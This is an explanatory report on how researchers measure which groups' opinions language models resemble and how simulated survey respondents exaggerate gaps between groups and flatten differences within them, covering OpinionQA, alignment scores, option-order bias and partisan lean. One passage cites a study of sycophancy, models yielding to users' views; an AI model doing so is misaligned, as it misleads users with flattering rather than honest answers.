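# Whose opinions language models reflect, and how they distort the groups they simulate

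## What it means for a language model to reflect or simulate an opinion

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them questions that have no correct answer, such as whether abortion should be legal or how far to trust scientists. The chatbots' answers resemble the views of some groups more than those of others. Researchers measure the resemblance by giving a model questions from polls that thousands of people have already answered and comparing its answers with theirs.

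Researchers put survey questions to a model in two ways. Sometimes they name no person or group and look for the people whose views are closest to the model's answers. At other times they tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats or people over 65, and compare its answers with what real members of that group told pollsters. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

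### Why the question arose in 2022 and 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chatbots were giving opinions to a large public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) cited early cases in which DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had answered that the death penalty should not exist, and Anthropic's models had generated text denying that AI threatens humanity's survival. Nobody could predict which opinion a model would express on such a question, because many people influenced it, from the internet users who wrote the training text to the developers. In a Stanford University policy brief published in September 2023, Santurkar and colleagues described the worry that chatbot text might shift people's political beliefs without their noticing.

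Social scientists proposed using language models to simulate people. Two months before ChatGPT's release, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate the participants of real studies, with one "silicon subject" for each person. Researchers now call a collection of such simulated answers a silicon sample. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, suggested that economists use a model as they use *Homo economicus*, the idealised decision-maker of economic theory. Economists would give the model money, information and preferences, place it in a scenario and observe what it does.

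Simulated answers appealed to researchers largely because surveying people is expensive and some groups are hard to reach. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) noted that such answers could supplement or replace human data if they were good proxies for it. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggested a more modest use in piloting, where a researcher could try several wordings of a question on a model before paying people to answer it. All of these uses depend on the model accurately reproducing other people's answers, so a lean that troubles the public in a chatbot is a source of error for social scientists.

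### How a model comes to answer a question

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they give the model the opening of a document, such as a book, news article or forum thread, and adjust the model until it predicts well what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model with only this training a base model. Because a base model continues text, researchers usually get an opinion from it by writing the start of an interview or questionnaire and letting the model fill in the reply, which can ramble. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) collected free-text answers from three base models and could match only 79 to 87 percent of them, depending on the model, to one of the survey's answer options.

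Training on human feedback then turns the base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to copy, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method worked well enough to spread. Raters preferred the output of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly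 their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

Both kinds of model assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This makes it easy to give them a multiple-choice survey. The researcher types in the question and its options, labelled A, B, C and so on, followed by "Answer:", and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. The researcher then discards all other tokens and rescales the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent. The result is the model's opinion distribution, the share of probability on each answer. It can be compared with a group's opinion distribution, which is the share of the group's members who chose each answer.

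Repeated sampling is another way to get a distribution. The researcher asks the same question many times, lets the model write its reply each time, and counts the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues drew 100 replies per question. The count is informative only if the program picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. A program that always picks the most likely word will tend to return the same answer every time, even if another answer was almost as likely.

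The two methods can give different results. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter to which a model gave the highest probability with the answer it then wrote. In models trained to follow instructions, the letter often failed to match the written answer, especially on sensitive topics where the model might decline to answer. The order of the options also affects letter probabilities. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from the US Census Bureau's annual household survey to 43 models, all of them were biased towards whichever answer was labelled "A". With GPT-2, an early model, reversing the two answers to the question about a person's sex could turn a mostly male simulated population into a mostly female one. Researchers can remove much of this bias by shuffling the options and averaging over the orderings. Even so, a model has no single opinion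 distribution independent of how it is asked, and a result from letter probabilities may not hold for the text that chatbot users read.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

Comparing a model's answers with a population's is only useful if the human answers represent that population. Most of the American work relies on the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation whose standing panel is a probability survey. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew selects roughly 10,000 adults at random from across the country. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every adult has some chance of selection. The results of an online poll open to anyone may describe only the people who choose to take polls.

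Random selection still leaves an unrepresentative sample, because some people are more likely to respond than others and because Pew sometimes recruits extra members of small groups so it can report on them separately. Weighting corrects for this. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population but 20 percent of the sample, each of its members counts as half a person. An answer's share is the sum of the weights of everyone who chose it, divided by the sum of all the weights. Santurkar and colleagues built their human distributions from Pew's data this way, for the population as a whole and for 60 subgroups defined by traits such as age, party, race or religion.

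### One question, asked plainly and asked "as a Democrat"

In the spring of 2017, Pew Research Center asked Americans how much the ease of obtaining guns legally contributes to gun violence in the country. They could answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" or "not at all". In Pew's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, 60 percent of adults gave one of the first two answers. The figure was 76 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party. According to Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017), 43 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans answered "a great deal".

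A model's default opinion is the answer it gives when the prompt names no person or group. Suppose a model is given the same question with only the answer options, and it puts 70 percent of its probability on the first two answers. That share is 6 points from the Democrats', 10 from the whole public's and 31 from the Republicans', so on this question the model reflects Democratic views best. This alone does not show that the model is wrong, because the prompt did not tell it whom to match. Nor could it have matched everyone, since the parties are 37 points apart and any model's distances from the two must add up to at least 37 points. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) point out in *Speak vs. Know* that a model returns the same distribution for every group unless it is instructed to speak for someone. Critics who call a default opinion wrong must therefore first say whom the model should resemble,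 and Santurkar and colleagues doubted that an exact match to the American public would always be desirable.

The other way of asking adds a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits, in this case someone who considers themselves a Democrat. Each answer the model gives under such a prompt is a simulated respondent. The prompt also settles the standard for judging the answers, which should resemble those of actual Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues used this question to illustrate their method, with a prompt steering OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 towards Democrats. They report the model's probabilities as natural logarithms, so an entry of −0.6 for "a great deal" means a probability of e to the power −0.6, or about 0.55. Converted and rescaled, the entries compare with Pew's figures as follows.

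| Answer | Log probability in the model | Model answering as a Democrat | Democrats (Pew, 2017) | Republicans (Pew, 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | −0.6 | 55% | 43% | 15% |
| A fair amount | −0.8 | 45% | about 33% | about 24% |
| Not too much, or not at all | −13.4 and −14.8 | under 0.001% | about 24% | about 61% |

The model correctly identifies the most common answer and the second most common, but it misses the quarter of Democrats who see little or no connection between legal access and gun violence. In a silicon sample of 1,000 drawn from these probabilities, one would expect no such people, whereas 1,000 real Democrats would include about 240. One question and one old model cannot establish how models behave in general, but the example shows that a simulation can identify a group's leading opinion correctly and still misdescribe the group. Simulations can also misstate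 the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models with assistant training made subgroups differ about twice as much as they really do.

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of Democrats would choose each answer. This request resembles a persona prompt, but the model estimates Democrats' answers instead of answering as a Democrat. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first task estimation and the second emulation, and they attribute much of the conflict among published results to studies that conflate the two. Liu and colleagues tried both on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They compared the answer to which a model assigned the largest percentage for a group with the answer it was most likely to give when told to respond as a typical member of that group. The two differed on 37 percent of the questions, averaged over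 three models. A model can therefore estimate a group's answers more accurately than it imitates them.

### Reflecting an opinion without holding one

A model can reflect or simulate an opinion without believing anything. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" (LM for language model) throughout their paper, but they say in a footnote that this is for brevity. They don't think the models have opinions of their own, only that they reflect those of the people involved in designing them. One reason for this caution is that the same model can answer the gun question as a Democrat and then as a Republican, and it would be odd to say it holds both views.

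Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, much as a novelist does, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant whom users meet. They think it is sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs, as we do of a fictional character's, but risky to attribute those beliefs to the model that generates the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a default opinion belongs to the Assistant, and a persona prompt is a request for a different character. The measurements do not depend on this account, because they concern only the models' answers.

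A model may resemble a group without having been shaped by it, although the word "reflect" can suggest otherwise. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct for percentages across the answer options without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their people's answers matched the result. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. This is probably because Mongolian respondents were split almost evenly among the options and the model's percentages were fairly even too, and two nearly flat distributions are always close to each other. Liu and colleagues do not rule out a real affinity between the model's answers and Mongolian opinion, but the ranking alone cannot establish one.

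## How a model's answers are compared with a group's

Which group a model seems to resemble, if any, depends partly on how researchers measure the distance between two sets of answers. Much of the work on American opinion follows OpinionQA, the dataset and scoring method that Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023. Its score measures how close two opinion distributions are. A simulation can score well and still misrepresent the groups in it, so researchers also measure the gaps between groups and the spread of answers within them.

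### The OpinionQA questions and groups

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls, which Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Each poll covered a subject such as guns, driverless vehicles or trust in science, and had roughly 70 to 140 questions and about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. The 60 groups come from twelve traits, among them income and attendance at religious services. The groups overlap, because one person may be a Republican, a Southerner and a widow. A model that resembles one group will tend to resemble others that share many of its members.

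Pew's panellists answer a whole questionnaire, but the researchers gave a model one question at a time. The researchers therefore rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and made each item in a list a separate question, such as one asking how much money affects your happiness in life. They dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

Pew also records refusals. A refusal can't be ranked on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers left it out when they rescaled the letter probabilities and compared refusal rates separately. Suppose a model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, "Refused" 0.05, and all other tokens together 0.15. The four answers add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives an opinion distribution of 37.5, 25, 12.5 and 25 percent. The refusal rate is 0.05 divided by 0.85, the total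 for the four answers and "Refused", or about 6 percent.

Rescaling can hide how little of the model's probability went to the available answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answer letters typically received at least 30 percent on average, and notably more in models trained with human feedback. For a model near 30 percent, the opinion distribution reflects only about a third of the probability the model assigned to what it would write next.

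### The alignment score

Most opinion questions have ordered answer options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that puts it all on "not at all" is as wrong as it can be. Many standard measures compare the shares option by option, so they give these two models the same error. Santurkar and colleagues chose the 1-Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart the options are.

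The answer options are numbered from 1 to N. The distance between two distributions of answers, WD, is the least movement that turns one into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as 1, and moving a tenth of them by one option counts as 0.1. For ordered options, WD can be calculated by comparing the share of answers at or before each option, except the last, in the two distributions. WD is the sum of the differences between these shares, with each difference counted as positive.

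WD can be at most N − 1, when every answer has to move from one end of the scale to the other. Dividing by this maximum puts questions with different numbers of options on the same footing:

alignment score = 1 − WD / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical on every question, and a score of 0 means they are always at opposite ends of the answer scale. Some questions end with an option such as "neither", which doesn't fit into the order of the other answers, so the researchers give it the average of the other answers' values. For a Pew question on whether economic conditions are helping or hurting white people, the four answers from "helping a lot" to "hurting a lot" become 1 to 4, and "neither helping nor hurting" becomes 2.5.

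Suppose 40 percent of a group choose the first of four ordered options, 30 percent the second, 20 percent the third and 10 percent the last, while a model always picks the first. For the group's answers to match the model's, 30 percent would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps. WD is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A second model answers uniformly at random. Its cumulative shares for the first three options are 25, 50 and 75 percent, against 40, 70 and 90 percent for the group. The differences of 15, 20 and 15 points add up to a WD of 0.5, and the score is 0.83.

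| Model's answers | Distribution (%) | WD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the second option | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the first option | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| The group's shares in reverse | 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the last option | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The random model scores highest, although its answers don't depend on the question, because an even distribution is never far from a divided group's answers, as the Mongolian ranking showed. A model that reverses the group's opinions scores as well as one that always gives the group's most common answer. A model can therefore score well without any understanding of the group. No model could have scored below 0.33 here, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than 0 to 1.

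A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Santurkar and colleagues included a random model. They also calculated scores between pairs of human groups on divisive topics, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change, to let readers compare a model's distance from the public with a familiar political divide.

### The gap between groups and the spread within them

A researcher who simulates several groups usually wants to know how they differ, but the alignment score does not separate errors in those differences from other errors. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. The real groups average 70 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 25, which is roughly how far a typical member's answer is from the group's average. The simulated groups average 85 and 15, each with a standard deviation of 10.

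The overall average is 50 in both cases, so a researcher who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. The gap ratio is the difference between the simulated groups divided by the difference between the real ones. Here it is 70/40, or 1.75, so the model exaggerates the difference between the groups. The spread ratio is the standard deviation within a simulated group divided by the standard deviation within the real group. Here it is 10/25, or 0.4, so the model also flattens the groups, and members of each simulated group agree with each other much more than real members do.

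Variance, the square of the standard deviation, shows how the two errors combine. The total variance of all answers is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. For two groups of equal size, the between-group variance is the squared distance from either group's average to the overall average. It is 20² = 400 for the real groups and 35² = 1,225 for the simulated ones.

| | Real people | Simulated respondents |
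|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 400 | 1,225 |
| Variance within groups | 625 | 100 |
| Total variance | 1,025 | 1,325 |
| Standard deviation of all answers | 32 | 36 |
| Between-group share of the variance | 39% | 92% |

The standard deviation of all the simulated answers together is only slightly too large, because flattening the differences within groups removes most of the variance that exaggerating the differences between groups adds. The simulation would therefore pass a check of the overall average and spread, even though group membership accounts for 92 percent of the variance among simulated people and only 39 percent among real ones.

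Statisticians call this share eta squared. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, subtract its value among real people from its value in the simulation and treat a positive result as a sign of stereotyping. But a positive result cannot show which error the model made. In the example, the share would rise to 80 percent if the model got only the spread wrong, and to 66 percent if it got only the gap wrong. Only the two ratios together show whether a model has pushed groups apart, made their members too alike, or both.

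Gap ratios become very large when the real groups hardly differ. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a question asked whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The share of real respondents at the high end of the scale differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels. In answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it differed by 74 points, a gap ratio of about 16. A few such questions can dominate an average, which is a good reason to report the median, as Chen and colleagues do, along with the gaps in points.

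A simulation should not make people too predictable. Survey researchers treat an answer as partly a matter of chance. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people answer by averaging whichever considerations come to mind at that moment, so the same person may answer differently another day. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that simulated respondents' answers should therefore be about as predictable from their stated traits as those of real people with the same traits. A model can fail this standard by always giving a group's most common answer.

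### Baselines that use no language model

Since even a random model can score 0.83, researchers need to know how well a simple method would do. The simplest is to predict the survey average for every group. In the example, this means predicting 50 for both groups and missing each group's average by 20 points. The simulation misses by 15, so it is a little better than ignoring the groups.

A little more exaggeration would erase that advantage. When the overall average is right and the two groups are equal in size, the simulation's error for each group is half the real gap times (gap ratio − 1). Using the survey average for both groups gives an error of half the real gap, so a simulation with a gap ratio above 2 is less accurate than the survey average. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistant-trained models roughly double the differences between subgroups, which puts those models close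 to this limit.

A regression is a harder baseline to beat. It is a formula, fitted to real respondents' answers, that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, party and education. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, recommends giving the regression and the language model the same inputs and scoring both on the same people, whose answers the researcher did not use to fit the regression. Otherwise one may score better only because it had more information.

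Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. They fitted their baselines to half of the respondents and tested them on people from the other half. On the General Social Survey, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar traits predicted 58.9 percent of answers correctly, and a regression predicted 62.2 percent. The best of four language models matched the lookup table at 58.9 percent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table got 38.8 percent right, while the models got between 17 and 25 percent when they had to name a single answer.

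Counting correct predictions rewards flattening, because a model scores highest by always predicting each group's most common answer. A proper scoring rule instead grades the probabilities a forecaster gives to all the answers, and the forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses such a rule to compare models with a regression and with the answer frequencies of other respondents. Under proper scoring, the four models Chen and colleagues tested still did worse than the lookup table, though the two Claude models came close on the American questions.

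Baselines can also test whether a simulation reproduces the relations between answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-item questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered about their work. They combined six kinds of resemblance, including correlations between answers, into a score out of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how often each answer occurs and how the answers go together, scored 0.82 when fitted to other respondents' answers. The real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the models had received scored 0.89. That is a more sensible target than 1, because two samples of real people never match exactly.

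These baselines have an arguably unfair advantage over a language model because they learn from human answers to the question being tested. The appeal of a language model is that it can answer questions nobody has put to people yet, for which a researcher has no survey average to use instead. But where survey data do exist, a model that is no more accurate than a lookup table adds nothing to them, and its performance there is the best available evidence of how it will do on a new question.

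### Whether order and labels produce the answers

All these measures assume that a model's answers depend on what the options say. If the answers depend instead on which option is labelled A, the measures partly reflect the layout of the question. This is a real concern because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models were biased towards "A" when answering census questions. To measure this bias, they shuffled the answer options for 25 questions, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and recorded how often each model chose A. A model's "A-bias" is that frequency minus the frequency expected by chance, which is 1/k for k options. The bias is 0 for a model that ignores the letters and 0.5 for one that always answers A to a two-option question.

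The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Before the shuffling, the content of a question had little effect on how evenly a base model spread its probability across the answers. People split almost equally when asked their sex, and nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given base model divided its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other. Once the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random on every question. Models trained as assistants varied more, but their answers were still flatter than the population's. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

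These flat answers affect the alignment score, as the worked example suggests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared most aligned with whichever groups had the most evenly divided opinions, including on OpinionQA's questions. Base models had seemed closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the most evenly divided among the ideologies, incomes and religions in the data. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly divided answers among the age and marital status groups. The ranking of groups may therefore reflect how divided the groups are and contain little information about the models.

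Santurkar and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their analysis with the options of each question in a random order, and again with two other prompt formats on 500 of the questions. The scores fell slightly when the order changed, but the ranking of the models and the groups they most resembled stayed largely the same. This is good evidence that a preference for one letter did not create the ranking, because with shuffled options such a preference would favour different opinions on different questions. Shuffling does not address the point about divided groups, however, because a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will appear closest to the most divided group whatever their order.

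Shuffling can also remove information that respondents had. Pew does not randomise the order of answers that form a scale, because the order itself conveys information to respondents. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* accordingly advises researchers to present the options to the model as the survey presented them to people, randomising the order only if the survey did. If the survey used a fixed order, averaging the model's answers over every possible order includes versions of the question that no respondent saw. Reversing the scale is a milder test because the options still form a sequence. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale in half of its samples and pooled the two halves.

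### How far newer models still show the problem

Small models remain very sensitive to the order of the answer options. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the options moved the average answers of a model with about 3.5 billion parameters by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions, 25 times for each version of each question. All nine chose an answer more often when it came last than when it came first, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so more than 20 times as often. Larger models were less affected. After a reversal, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution on 69 percent of the questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 50 percent, and Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, on none.

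Tests of newer models suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in General Social Survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 9.8 percent of its answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 10.8 percent. On the World Values Survey, the figures were 14.3 and 22.6 percent. Some answers change by chance when researchers run the same prompt twice, but on the General Social Survey only 1.1 percent of Sonnet's answers and 2.6 percent of Haiku's changed this way.

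*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether six models give way to their users' views, also tested the effect of option order and mostly found small effects or none. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which moved by as much as 23 percentage points towards the last option in yes/no questions, but by 16 points towards the first when it restated its view in open form. In a small pilot with 256 respondents, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that reversing the option labels still shifted the predictions of models trained on survey data.

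The bias is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment because its direction is inconsistent. Some researchers find a preference for the letter A, others for the last option, and *GYROval* (2026) concludes from its review of the dispute that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can also give it a question without any content, measure which label it prefers, and divide that preference out of its real answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" in current models, including reasoning models, and suggests that this kind of calibration can often remove them. For the many commercial models that return only text, *GYROval* regards varying the order of the options as the only workable remedy.

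Order bias affects alignment scores more directly than it affects the evidence for exaggeration. Suppose that on a fifth of questions, a model picks the first option regardless of its persona. The differences between its simulated groups will shrink by a fifth. A bias that is equally strong for every group can therefore compress the differences between simulated groups, but it cannot make them larger than the differences between real groups.

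### Forced choice and open answers

Even a model with no order bias might answer differently if it could use its own words. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but there is no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

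Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. The most compliant model picked an option 76 percent of the time, and four never did. In a sample of 100 answers that did not pick one, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were outright refusals. The researchers then insisted on a choice, in one version adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. This made some models choose more often, had almost no effect on GPT-4, and made Llama 2 choose less often than a plain instruction did. The researchers argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of a political leaning.

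In the final comparison, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to write free-form responses, such as a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in the open format on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must consistently push these models towards agreeing or towards disagreeing.

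Open answers also changed with small differences in the prompt, so they are not necessarily truer. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions across ten open prompts and on 23 across ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt. Röttger and colleagues caution that the improvement may only reflect a general tendency to disagree in open text. The better format depends on the purpose. People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so open answers are more relevant to worries about a chatbot's default opinions. A researcher who wants simulated respondents to stand in for a Pew sample needs answers chosen from Pew's options, and the multiple-choice format is closer to what the panellists faced.

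Later tests show that smaller changes of format matter too. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on OpinionQA questions, using answer scales of different lengths. Their alignment was substantially worse on two-point scales and fairly stable from four points upwards. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's models whether one business model was better than another. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when it had to choose between yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" when it answered on a five-point scale or gave a probability. The reasoning model o4-mini was much more consistent.

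The choice of questionnaire can also change a model's apparent politics. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models answered 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and came out left of centre compared with 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. Nine leading models then voted on 48 Swiss referenda, and their votes were closest to the recommendations of centrist parties. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than a left or right position. The referenda also dealt with more concrete proposals than the questionnaire did, so question format cannot explain the whole difference.

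## Whose opinions models give when no group is named

Santurkar and colleagues gave the first systematic answer in 2023 with OpinionQA. They put its questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs without naming any group, and none matched the American public well. Those models are now obsolete. Researchers studying their successors have concentrated on the narrower question of which of America's two main parties the models resemble. Most studies find a lean towards the Democrats, but its size, and for some models its direction, depends on how researchers measure it.

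### What OpinionQA found in 2023

The nine models ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters and included both base models and models trained with human feedback. Santurkar and colleagues also compared each of their 60 human groups with the whole public, and every group was closer to the public than any of the models were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change, or agnostics from Orthodox Christians on abortion.

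OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, scored lower than the base model davinci. Part of this drop arose because text-davinci-003 put over 99 percent of its probability on one answer to most questions, which the score penalises even when that answer is the most popular one. The low score is good evidence that text-davinci-003 failed to reproduce the public's disagreements, but weak evidence that it favoured unpopular answers.

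The opinions of base models from both companies were closest to those of people on lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and AI21's feedback-trained model was similar to these base models. The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid, and of people who had no religion or followed one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. None of the nine models closely matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons or people who often attend religious services.

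The base models' ranking may only reflect how divided the groups are, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues objected. That explains text-davinci-003's results poorly, because its answers were far from evenly spread across the options. On contentious topics, its answers were close to those liberals and moderates would give if almost everyone in each group chose that group's most common answer.

The resemblance also varied by subject. Santurkar and colleagues divided the questions into 23 topics and calculated how often the group closest to a model overall was also closest on individual topics. The rate was fairly low for all nine models. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, whose answers were generally liberal, were closest to conservatives on religion.

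Naming a group helped only a little. The researchers chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and told the model about the group in three ways: as its answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept the version that best matched the group's real answers. This favored the models, because no one could pick the best version without those answers. All the models except ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, came somewhat closer to the groups they were told to imitate. But the scores of all the groups tended to rise together, so a model still did worst with the groups it had matched badly before, and none of the disparities disappeared.

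### Current models on policy surveys

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared language models with American voters in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, and have since extended the work to 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which 60,000 Americans answered. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each person's or model's answers to one number that captures as much of the variation between respondents as possible. In practice this number orders people from Democratic to Republican, with strong Democrats averaging about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

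Every model had a negative score, which put it on the Democratic side of the scale. GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the most conservative models compared, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, were more conservative on average than those of other developers.

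The prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter, so these answers are not quite default opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether this mattered by asking the questions again without the instruction. Removing it changed the answers about as much as changing its verb did, for example from "pretend" to "imagine". When they asked the models to answer as language models, several refused to take a position, but those that answered mostly kept their earlier views.

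The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, where a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large was liberal on immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

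Aldahoul and colleagues measured how much each respondent mixed liberal and conservative answers by scoring each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then taking the variance. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and was 0.79 for the median voter. With this coding, a variance of 0.60 means that about 82 percent of the answers fall on one side, and 0.79 means about 73 percent. The models still mix liberal and conservative views, as they did in 2023, but less than a typical voter does.

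### Written answers and how people judge them

Surveys make a model choose between fixed answers, which chatbot users rarely ask it to do. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead tested written replies to 200 questions from Reddit on 20 disputed issues. Some of the questions were neutral and others were angry or partisan. In the study, 7,434 Americans gave their own position on an issue, then rated how much they approved of a reply without knowing which model wrote it. Approval runs from 0 to 1. The first five rows below are for default replies, and in the last row GPT 5.4 was told to give each side a paragraph.

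| Model | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok, xAI's model, was nearly even because liberals approved of it less. Conservatives liked it no better than GPT 5.4 and less than Claude. Grok's average also hides differences between issues. Liberals liked its replies on abortion more than conservatives did, while the reverse was true on deportation. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, conservatives liked most of the models' default replies more than liberals did.

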